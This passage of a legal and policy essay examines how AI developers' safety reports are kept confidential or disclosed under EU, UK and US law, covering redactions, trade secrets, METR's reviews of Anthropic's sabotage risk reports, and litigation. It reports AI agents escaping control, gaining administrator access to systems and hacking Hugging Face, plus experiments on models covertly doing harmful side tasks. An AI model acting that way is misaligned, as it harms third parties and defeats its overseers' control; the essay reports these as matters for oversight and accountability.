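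The Commission can also disclose information that a company considers confidential if it finds "an overriding interest in its disclosure". It must first give the company a week to object, and then adopt a reasoned decision if it still wants to proceed. California's law does not provide for this kind of disclosure or for warning the company beforehand.

### The United Kingdom's voluntary system

No British law requires a developer to let the AI Security Institute test a model. The Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, relies on agreements that developers can abandon. The British government has published general memorandums of understanding with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that give few details about how the Institute tests their models. The White House has reportedly asked companies to let US officials test new models first.

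The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to the department, and therefore to the Institute. A journalist who asked for its file on the invented model should get an answer within 20 working days. The department could consider several exemptions.

| Exemption | What it covers | Does the Act require a public interest test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 23 | Information from or about security bodies such as GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | No |
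| Section 24 | Other information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| Section 38 | Information whose release would be likely to endanger someone's health or safety | Yes |
| Section 41 | Information from someone else, if disclosing it would be an actionable breach of confidence | No, but confidence law has its own |
| Section 43 | Trade secrets, and information likely to harm someone's commercial interests | Yes |

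Where the test applies, the department must release the information unless the public interest in keeping it secret outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. A minister can sign a certificate stating that information falls under the national security exemption, but the department still has to weigh the public interest. The requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then to a tribunal.

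Section 41 would most naturally cover the developer's own report. The information must be confidential, and the developer must have shared it in circumstances that created a duty of secrecy, so an official can't make a trivial or public fact confidential just by promising to keep it secret. The Act requires no public interest test here, but a court can excuse a breach of confidence if disclosure serves the public interest, so the department has to consider whether that defence would succeed. The defence might succeed for a finding that the company had hidden a serious danger, but the balance starts in favour of keeping the confidence.

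The exemption fits the Institute's own test results less well. As with CAISI and the hearing aids, the government obtained the model from outside but produced the scores itself. The developer could argue that the scores reveal confidential facts about its model. If that argument failed, the department would have to rely on exemptions such as sections 24, 38 and 43, and weigh the public interest for each.

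The department might use section 38 to withhold a transcript that explains how to grow a pathogen, whereas CAISI would probably have to classify it. If GCHQ staff had contributed to the test, section 23 could cover their material, and the journalist could not argue under the Act that the public interest favoured releasing it.

The Information Commissioner does not appear to have ruled on a request for one of the Institute's full model evaluations. The public knows about these evaluations mainly from what the Institute and the developers choose to publish.

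In 2024, the Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it planned to publish selected results but withhold proprietary and sensitive information. It would also keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, followed this approach, drawing on tests of more than 30 models but mostly describing trends across them. It reported that testers took about ten minutes to find a way around one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later, but it left out the method, which attackers could have used.

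The Institute sometimes publishes results for a named model. In April 2026 it described how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview performed in hacking tests, including a simulated attack on a company's network. Developers also disclose some of the Institute's findings. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards, and described some of the resulting fixes. The reports themselves stayed private. The public therefore gets some useful results, but the Institute can publish less about one model than another without explaining why.

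### Where the public interest can override secrecy

A journalist who wanted only the threshold statement (A) would face a different legal test in each place.

| Who holds the report | Main ground for refusal | Can the public interest in disclosure override it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | Commercial interests or an investigation | Yes, if the requester shows that it is overriding |
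| European Commission | Public security | No |
| UK government | National security, safety or commercial interests | Yes, unless the case for secrecy is stronger |
| UK government | Information given in confidence | Only through the defence in confidence law |
| UK government | Material from or about security bodies | No |
| US federal agency | Confidential business information | No, but the agency usually has to foresee harm from release |
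| US federal agency | Properly classified information | No |
| California, New York or Illinois | The special exemptions for AI filings | No |

In Brussels the journalist would have to prove an overriding public interest in disclosure, but in London the department would have to show that the case for keeping the Institute's own finding secret was stronger than the case for releasing it. She could argue that people need to know about the danger, and that a general statement gives attackers little help. Neither argument would help her obtain an internal-use summary from Cal OES.

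The UK's test therefore favours the requester most, but the UK also depends most on developers' goodwill. The department could argue, as CAISI might, that releasing the finding would lead developers to stop cooperating. The Commission would find that argument harder to make about a Model Report, because the AI Act lets it demand information from developers and fine those that refuse.

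## What may a developer black out as a trade secret, and who checks?

The European Union's code requires signatories to give the AI Office their Model Reports, including any trade secrets. California, New York and Illinois let developers choose what to black out of the safety documents they publish, and none of these states requires them to give officials the unredacted versions. How much a developer can properly hide depends partly on what counts as a trade secret.

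### The two-part test

The main American definitions of a trade secret come from the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law from 1979 that almost every state has adopted in some version, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal statute. Under both, information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Its owner must also take reasonable steps to keep it secret.

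California's definition of a trade secret, which *CA Educ Code Section 89916.5* repeats, omits the model law's requirement that others could not readily find the information out. Instead, someone accused of stealing a secret has to raise as a defence that others could readily have found it out. New York never adopted the model law, and its judges still use older rules that mainly protect information a business uses continuously.

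The redaction clauses in the three AI laws mention trade secrets without defining them, so a court would probably turn to the state's ordinary trade secret law. In the invented bioweapons report, the training methods (F) are the most likely to qualify as trade secrets, because a rival could save money by copying them and developers usually guard them closely. Anything the company has already described in a research paper would not qualify.

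The test design (C) could qualify as a trade secret if the developer's staff wrote the questions and worked out how to get the model to show the capability. But the current clauses protect only "the frontier developer's trade secrets". If an outside laboratory owns the test, the developer would need another ground for blacking it out.

Scores (B) are weaker candidates for trade secret protection because, once a model is on the market, a rival can run a public benchmark on it and get roughly the same result. Scores from a private test, or from a version with the safeguards removed, are harder to reproduce, and a detailed breakdown might show a rival where to direct its research.

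The transcripts (D) may have commercial value in bulk, since a rival could train its own model on them, but a single answer about growing a pathogen has little. The real reason to black out that answer is safety, which the clauses cover separately. Unfixed weaknesses (E) likewise fit the cybersecurity ground better than the trade secret one.

### Can the danger itself be a trade secret?

The developer's lawyers could reasonably argue for blacking out the statement that the model crossed a danger threshold (A). The definitions of a trade secret cover potential as well as actual value, and they set no minimum length or complexity. In 2014 a California appeals court accepted that even a design idea can be a trade secret. A rival that learned of the crossing would know the capability was achievable, and might change its research plans or hurry its own release. If the model was not yet released,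 the statement could also reveal that a much stronger product was coming.

However, a rival can't build anything with the statement. Most of the harm to the developer would come from worried customers, regulators and journalists, but the legal test concerns the value of keeping information from people who could exploit it. New York's older rules favour the developer even less, because they generally exclude information about single events in the running of a business.

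The best argument against letting a developer black out its main result as a trade secret is that the AI laws require it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and "the results" when it releases a model. That requirement would achieve very little if the developer could withhold the main result. Developers have also volunteered similar information. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons.

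I think the developer should lose this argument for a released model. Its commercial case is stronger for an unreleased model, but the developer needs it less, because these laws don't require it to publish a transparency report until release.

### What the redaction clauses require

The three clauses are nearly identical. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a frontier developer make redactions "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

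A rule that allows only "necessary" redactions is strict. If a paragraph contains one secret number, the developer should black out only that number. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed "reasonably necessary" redactions, which sounds more lenient. But a strict standard only matters if someone can compare the redacted version with the original.

The duty to explain is looser. A developer could probably satisfy it by writing "technical details of training, withheld as a trade secret". Readers would then know what sort of thing is missing, but not whether it affects the conclusion. Developers sometimes need to be this vague because a precise description could disclose the secret, but the vagueness also makes it hard for outsiders to recognise a bad redaction.

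The five-year rule makes developers keep the unredacted text as evidence, but gives no one a right to see it. The period may also be too short, since the present laws would let a developer delete the hidden passages after five years even if people were still using the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to keep the unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

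SB 1047 would also have made developers record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. The current redaction clauses preserve only what a developer removed from a published document, so they don't cover test logs that the document never mentioned.

Governments have a constitutional reason to let companies redact trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising not to. A federal appeals court relied on that decision in 2002 when it blocked a Massachusetts law that could have led to the publication of cigarette makers' ingredient lists. A state that forced developers to publish their training methods could expect a similar lawsuit. The risk would be much lower if officials read the methods in confidence, because competitors would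 not see them.

### The summary leaves no black ink

The clauses apply when a developer "publishes" documents, so they cover the frontier AI framework and the transparency report but not the internal-use risk summary, which goes only to the state. New York's clause is narrower still. It covers only documents under section 1421, and the duty to file the summary is in section 1422.

Read strictly, this means a developer has no permission to black out anything it sends to Cal OES. In practice, that may be weaker than the rule for public documents, even though it sounds tougher. The developer decides what to put in its summary, so it can leave out the training methods, the test design and most of the results without redacting anything.

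A developer that omits information also doesn't have to mark the place, give a reason or keep the missing text, as it would have to with a redaction. If it writes to Cal OES that it "assessed biological risks and applied appropriate safeguards", the official reading this can't tell whether the full assessment runs to two pages or two hundred, or whether it includes a finding like (A).

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk sets some limit. A summary that called the invented model harmless would violate the ban. One that left out an alarming detail might also mislead, but the state would have to show that it did, and the developer could answer that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

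The transparency report has a similar weakness, since the law requires only summaries of the assessments there too. A developer can avoid redactions by writing short, general paragraphs, so a heavily redacted report may come from a more open company than a report with no redactions.

### Who can read the original?

Legislators have considered giving officials much more access. SB 1047 would have entitled California's attorney general to read unredacted copies of the safety protocol and the audit report on request. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a copy of New York's original law in a database of AI laws, shows that the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have seen a safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers could have redacted trade secrets from the public version, but not from the version these officials saw.

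The New York State Senate's text of the 2026 amendment repeals that article and replaces it with a new one. The new transparency section still lets developers redact, but it no longer gives officials the right to see what was redacted.

| Law | What officials can read | Who else sees the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Unredacted safety protocol and audit report, on request | The auditor |
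| New York's 2025 text (replaced in 2026) | Safety protocol, on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | The law names nobody |
| California SB 53 (in force) | The published version | The law names nobody |
| New York's 2026 text (from 1 January 2027) | The published version | The law names nobody |
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | The audit report, with redactions | The auditor |

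California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and a document with needless redactions is arguably not compliant. He could demand the unredacted original during an investigation. But he would first need some reason to suspect a particular redaction, and the public description of it might not give him one.

Illinois relies on auditors to check redactions. Its act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The auditor must then report whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10. That section contains the redaction clause, so the auditor should be checking whether the redactions were necessary.

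The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can also make the auditor work on its premises, ban copying and restrict note-taking. These precautions make sense for files a foreign state might want to steal, but they could also make it hard for the auditor to back up a criticism that the developer later disputes.

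The audit report then goes to the developer before the state gets it. The developer publishes a copy with "appropriate redactions" and sends the same copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. The act also gives them access "upon request", but again "with redactions", so a request appears to get them nothing more. If the auditor explains in detail why a redaction was unjustified, the developer might black out part of the explanation.

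### What an outside reader found at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried a voluntary version of this kind of check. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic blacked out parts of the public report, but gave the full text to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions.

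In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered what kinds of passage Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were right. It also considered whether Anthropic had weighed those reasons fairly against the public's interest in transparency, and whether any hidden passage mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report. The review describes the redactions as relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Most of this corresponds to (F) in the invented report. METR agreed that the details would plausibly help competitors, and found the redactions justified on balance.

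It also confirmed that the public version marked every place where Anthropic had cut something. A reader can't learn that from the document alone.

One of the hidden passages did matter to the conclusions. Anthropic had estimated how much more "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training techniques, went into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR used this estimate and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 in deciding how far to trust the report's claims about what the models could do. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figures but recommended summarising them. The final report discloses that METR received them, but readers still had to take METR's word for part of the reasoning.

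The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, drew slightly more criticism. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them "intellectual property protection" and the fifth "public safety". METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and it would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security".

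METR concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released some information from one of them with little harm. One of the four labels was imprecise, and one of the five redactions was longer than necessary. These are minor faults, but the overlong redaction would break a law that permits only "necessary" redactions. The imprecise label would also matter if the information was sensitive but had no value as a trade secret.

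### The material outside the report

METR learned at least as much from information that Anthropic had never put in the report. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions. It disclosed, for example, that one of its experiments on whether the model could secretly carry out harmful side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it more suspicious of the other experiments. METR put that in its review, but did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each such piece of information in the report.

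A third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the work of its researchers. The section had no marked redactions for METR to judge. Anthropic relied heavily on an internal survey of 16 staff and originally claimed that none believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR judged the published claim inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

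A reviewer who checked only the redacted text would have missed this. Someone checking what a developer keeps secret needs access to the evidence behind the report and the right to ask questions. Illinois comes closer to giving its auditors those powers than SB 1047 would have come to giving them to the attorney general.

METR was also in a weaker position than an auditor because it was working under a non-disclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says each company approved which of its non-public information could appear.

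Lucas Sato of METR has listed what METR left out of another report after OpenAI reviewed it, including some longer extracts from a model's reasoning. He wrote that the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought such a review was reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". A state that relied on this kind of report to enforce its law would be using it for a purpose METR didn't design it for.

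The reviews also provide little information about the redactions that worry people most. The sabotage reports concern models acting on their own, and METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic also volunteered for review, which a company with something to hide would be less likely to do.

### What chemical companies claimed

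There are too few AI risk reports to estimate how often developers claim too much as trade secrets. Chemical companies have been making such claims for decades, and in much larger numbers.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and can mark parts of its notice as confidential business information. Before 2016, companies usually didn't have to justify these claims unless the EPA asked. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in *Chemical Regulation* (2005), using EPA figures and staff interviews. About 95% of the notices contained some information that the company claimed was confidential. The EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those.

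The figures show that many companies made claims they weren't prepared to defend, and that a regulator with few staff challenged very few of them. They don't show that nearly all claims were bad, because the EPA picked out claims that looked both doubtful and important, mainly in health and safety studies. Some companies may also have dropped a valid claim because defending it would have cost more than the secret was worth.

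Since Congress changed the rules in 2016, companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. The EPA must review most claims that hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of the others.

The reform's results are hard to measure. In February 2019 the EPA announced that 40,655 chemicals on its inventory were in commercial use and that the identities of 32,898 were public. Companies were still keeping the other 19% secret. In 2010 *The Washington Post* had reported a similar share, nearly 20%, for the whole inventory, but the two figures cover different sets of chemicals, and in 2019 the EPA had yet to review most of the older claims. It later moved several hundred identities to the public list because companies had not kept up their claims. I don't know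 of a study that compares the rate of unjustified claims before and after the reform, which would be a better measure.

Oil and gas companies have made similar trade secret claims about the fluid they pump underground to crack rock in hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. Many states require them to list the fluid's chemicals on a public website, FracFocus, but let them withhold trade secrets, often without any advance check. The EPA studied more than 39,000 FracFocus forms from 2011 to early 2013. Companies had withheld 11% of the ingredient entries, and more than 70% of the forms had at least one ingredient withheld.

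In *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (2016), Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu extended the analysis to about 96,000 forms, up to April 2015, and found a withholding rate of 16.5%. Companies that listed all their chemicals together, without linking them to commercial products, withheld about a quarter as much as companies that listed each chemical under the product that contained it.

A recipe for fracking fluid can be a real secret, so a high rate of withholding doesn't prove abuse. The difference between the formats suggests that the valuable secret was often the link between a chemical and a product, and that companies could safely name the chemical once they left out that link. But the companies chose their own format, so the second group may have been more open to begin with.

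A developer could do the same. It might be unwilling to publish a score beside a description of the training method that produced it, but have no commercial reason to withhold the score if that description were left out.

### How far the comparison holds

The chemical evidence applies imperfectly to AI. Chemical companies could mark a notice confidential by ticking a box, but AI developers have to publicly describe and justify each redaction. There are so few large frontier developers that a journalist could read every justification. Parts of an AI report might also show someone how to kill people, which a chemical's identity rarely does, so AI developers will sometimes have good reasons for secrecy that chemical companies lacked. METR's reviews, though limited, show one developer redacting modestly.

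The AI laws are weaker in another respect. Chemical companies withheld information from the public, but the EPA had the full notice and could challenge a claim when it had time. Cal OES has only the published document and a summary. If chemical companies often overclaimed even though the regulator held the original, AI developers will probably do so at least as often, unless fear of embarrassment deters them.

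California treats chemical trade secrets more strictly than AI ones. A rule on chemical accident prevention plans, reproduced in the City of Petaluma's online code, requires the local agency to review each trade secret claim and separate the substantiated secrets from what the public may see. Another provision, on the legal website Counsel Stack, can't be used by a manufacturer to refuse to give the state information that the law requires. A third lets officials with health duties, and physicians who certify in writing to the agency, read designated secrets.

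Under rules like these, the developer in the invented report could keep (F) from its rivals while still letting a cleared official read it. Someone would also have to decide whether (A) was a trade secret. Cal OES could check a sample of redactions, so it wouldn't need enough experts to review them all. The federal chemical law requires the EPA to review only a quarter of routine claims, and a developer that didn't know which redactions would be checked would have to be ready to defend every one.

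## How can a confidential report still get out?

A public records exemption lets an agency withhold a report from members of the public who request it, but it doesn't let the agency or the developer withhold the report from a court. California's Public Records Act expressly preserves litigants' rights to *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand documents from the other and from outsiders. Anyone refusing such a demand needs a *privilege*, a legal right to withhold evidence.

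The clause of California's AI law that Counsel Stack reproduces exempts developers' filings from the Public Records Act, but it doesn't protect them from discovery in a lawsuit. Legislators can protect records from both kinds of disclosure. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court held that neither FOIA requesters nor litigants could get raw census data, because Congress had forbidden officials to disclose it.

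### A subpoena to the agency

Suppose someone uses the model in the hypothetical bioweapons report to make a toxin, and the injured people sue the developer in a California court. They subpoena Cal OES for the internal-use risk summary that the developer filed before releasing the model, hoping to prove that the developer knew of the danger.

Cal OES could claim the official-information privilege in section 1040 of California's Evidence Code, which covers information that a public employee acquired in confidence and that officials have not made public. The privilege is absolute if a statute forbids disclosure. Otherwise, the judge weighs the need for secrecy against the need for disclosure "in the interest of justice".

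The agency could reasonably argue that the privilege for internal-use summaries is absolute, since only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The plaintiffs could answer that this rule governs the agency's staff and doesn't mention judges. No such limit on readers clearly applies to incident reports, so a judge would probably weigh the interests for and against disclosure. Plaintiffs might also dispute that the agency acquired an incident report in confidence, since the promise of confidentiality comes from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page rather than the statute.

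If the judge can't decide without seeing the document, she can read it privately. She would probably ask whether the plaintiffs could get the same facts from the developer. If they could, they would have little need for the state's copy.

The plaintiffs would have a harder time getting documents from CAISI. A state court generally can't force a federal agency to produce documents, so the plaintiffs would have to ask the Commerce Department under its own rules for such requests. If it refused, they could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but judges often defer to the agency. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege for test results that would expose military or intelligence secrets, and a litigant can't overcome that privilege by showing need.

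### A demand to the developer

The developer has all six parts of the report. It can't claim the official-information privilege, which belongs to public bodies, so it has to rely on its own defences.

Section 1060 of California's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". A state appeals court set out how to apply this rule in *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), in which people suing over a tyre wanted the formula for its rubber. The owner must first show that the information is a trade secret. The other side must then show, with specific reasons, that it needs the secret to prove its case. If the other side shows this, the owner can still propose an alternative that would keep the lawsuit as fair as disclosure would. The court found that the plaintiffs had not shown enough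 need for the formula.

Under that test, the developer could probably keep its training methods (F) secret, because the plaintiffs could prove negligence without them. It would struggle to withhold the weaknesses in its safeguards (E), which would be central to the case. It would probably also have to hand over the threshold statement (A), which is barely a trade secret.

Developers might try to protect a report by having lawyers commission it. After hackers stole Capital One's customer data in 2019, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, reasoning that the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business purposes anyway. A developer would face the same difficulty with any assessment that the law requires. Sharing a privileged report can also destroy the privilege.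 In 2012 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to the government can't then use the privilege to withhold it from everyone else.

More often, the judge orders the company to hand over sensitive documents under a *protective order*, which limits who may read them and what they may do with them. A strict order might let only outside lawyers and experts read the material, and only on an offline computer. In *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations under a protective order, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the district judge upheld the decision in January 2026.

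Protective orders work best before trial. Once a party files a document to persuade a California judge to decide the case in its favor, the public can normally read it. To seal the document, the judge must find that an overriding interest supports secrecy and that there is a substantial probability disclosure would harm that interest. The judge must also seal as little as possible. The transcripts (D) would easily meet this standard, but a general statement that the model crossed a threshold probably would not.

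Lawyers can also disclose confidential material by mistake. In September 2023, unreleased plans for Xbox consoles appeared on a federal court's website during the government's challenge to a takeover by Microsoft. The judge traced them to files that Microsoft itself had supplied.

People outside a lawsuit can receive subpoenas too. During Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* quotes the founder of one of them, who said OpenAI had asked about every congressional office his group had spoken to. An outside tester that holds a copy of a capability report could receive a similar subpoena, and would probably have fewer lawyers than the developer.

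State attorneys general can demand documents without suing first. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for its safety protocols and records of how its models behaved, according to CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He and 14 other Republican attorneys general had already told the company to preserve its documents. These investigations do not always stay confidential. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that *The Wall Street Journal* saw and described the subpoena that 42 attorneys general sent OpenAI in June over its effects on users. The newspaper saw the questions rather than OpenAI's answers, but questions can reveal what investigators suspect.

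### What legislators can demand

FOIA "is not authority to withhold information from Congress", so if a congressional committee asked CAISI for the whole invented report, the centre could not cite a FOIA exemption to refuse. The Justice Department has long interpreted this as a right of committees and their chairs, so CAISI would treat an ordinary member writing on her own behalf like any other requester.

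The administration could still claim executive privilege, which protects some internal advice, or delay until the committee lost interest or its party lost its majority. A developer subpoenaed by a committee would have less protection than in court, since committees don't consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege.

Courts presume that committees will handle business secrets responsibly, and the federal appeals court in Washington held in 1979 that an agency can give Congress a document and still refuse to give it to the public. But little can stop a member of Congress who wants to publish such a document, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits and prosecutions over what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record.

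California's AI law lets officials send incident reports to the state legislature. Legislators can also get information by questioning officials in public. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, testified at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered the reporting laws. Snow's answer showed the public how the agency interpreted the law, without disclosing anyone's filing.

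### A federal law that keeps reports out of court

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 exempts companies' reports to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, from FOIA. It also bars litigants from obtaining the reports in discovery or using them as evidence. That ban also covers any drafts or notes that a company created solely to prepare a report. Reporting under the act does not waive a privilege, which avoids the problem that the 2012 ruling created. In most cases, federal and state regulators can't use what they learned solely from a report to bring an enforcement action against the company.

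The protection covers the report but not the underlying facts. If a hospital reports a break-in to CISA, someone suing the hospital can still demand its server logs and question its staff.

The confidentiality provisions in California's, New York's and Illinois's AI laws cover public records requests, access within government and sharing between agencies, but none contains a similar limit on the use of reports in court. A jury might therefore one day read a developer's filing, which gives companies another reason to write less. A clause like the federal one would weaken that incentive and do little harm to injured people's cases, because they could still get the original test results. It would do more harm if the filing were the only dated record that the company knew of the danger, so legislators might let courts admit a report solely to show what the company knew and when.

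### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI around 30 September 2026 and sued it on 16 November. His lawsuit shows that information a company gives investigators can become public, even when the company hands over few documents.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents over 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint contrasts the figure with 27 incidents that OpenAI had made public by then.

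The figure appears unredacted in the complaint's introduction. The state therefore got it from OpenAI, but the introduction doesn't specify whether it came in a briefing, a letter or a formal answer to a subpoena. A briefing is plausible, because the company says it gave Bonta's office several. Neither the introduction nor the coverage by NPR and IBTimes UK mentions a report to Cal OES. OpenAI may never have filed one about these events, since Cal OES considered even the Hugging Face attack below the legal threshold.

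The records exemption for AI filings would not have stopped Bonta from publishing the figure, because it covers reports to Cal OES, not what a company tells an investigator. Another California statute makes it a misdemeanour for state officers to disclose confidential business information from subpoenaed documents. But that statute lets them present their findings to a court, and a complaint is a public document.

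Bonta complains that he received very little else. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. His office told the Los Angeles Times that the company had not answered its "detailed questions" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). The most important redactions in this case may therefore be those OpenAI made before the state received the documents.

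OpenAI denies stonewalling. In Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office multiple times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. He also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. Both sides' accounts could be accurate, since a company can give several briefings and still withhold the documents that would let investigators check them.

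Without those documents, the public knows the total but not how serious most of the events were. IBTimes UK notes that the total doesn't mean OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful attacks. The company may have counted an agent that briefly reached a website it was supposed to avoid. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which Bonta blurred this distinction by calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

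The complaint also reveals some weaknesses, which is the kind of information part E of the invented report contains. Bonta alleges that a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, and that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes but let the training run continue for two more hours. OpenAI had already published some of the material he relies on, so the complaint probably gives attackers little new help.

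The lawsuit could reveal much more. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". OpenAI could ask for protective orders and sealing, but a judge would decide what it may withhold. If the two sides settle before trial, most of those documents could stay private. A settlement with the state would not necessarily end the demands for evidence, because a public interest law non-profit filed its own suit over the attack in September (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

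### Insiders

An employee can disclose a report's contents much faster than a lawsuit, which might take years. The whistleblower protection in California's AI law doesn't cover disclosures to the press. NPR reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

A disclosure to officials can still reach the press. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal company documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and shared many with *The Wall Street Journal*. Her lawyers sent redacted copies to Congress, and a group of news organisations then obtained them. The redactions mainly protected people's identities, so they did little to hide what the company had known.

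Journalists can usually publish a leaked document even if the source broke the law by handing it over. The Supreme Court held in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) that the First Amendment protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded call, because the call concerned a public issue and he had played no part in recording it.

Weapons instructions might be an exception. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A court might block publication of the invented report's transcripts for the same reason, but the order could no longer keep them secret once anyone had posted them online.

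### Break-ins

Governments have lost, or nearly lost, sensitive submissions before. Three American cases had quite different outcomes.

The closest comparison is CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system through which chemical plants reported what dangerous chemicals they held and how they protected them. An intruder got in through a flawed network device between 23 and 26 January 2024 and could have reached the plants' vulnerability assessments and security plans. CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken data, and said the files were encrypted and the intruder couldn't reach the keys. It still treated the breach as a major incident because the system held personal details of more than 100,000 people. Congress had let CISA's legal authority to demand the plants' information expire in July 2023, but CISA was still storing it when the breach happened six months later.

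In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, and copied companies' test filings, some of which contained unpublished earnings announcements. According to the SEC's 2019 lawsuit, traders made at least $4.1 million using information from at least 157 of those announcements. The SEC fixed the flaw in EDGAR in 2016, but did not realise until August 2017 that anyone might have profited from it.

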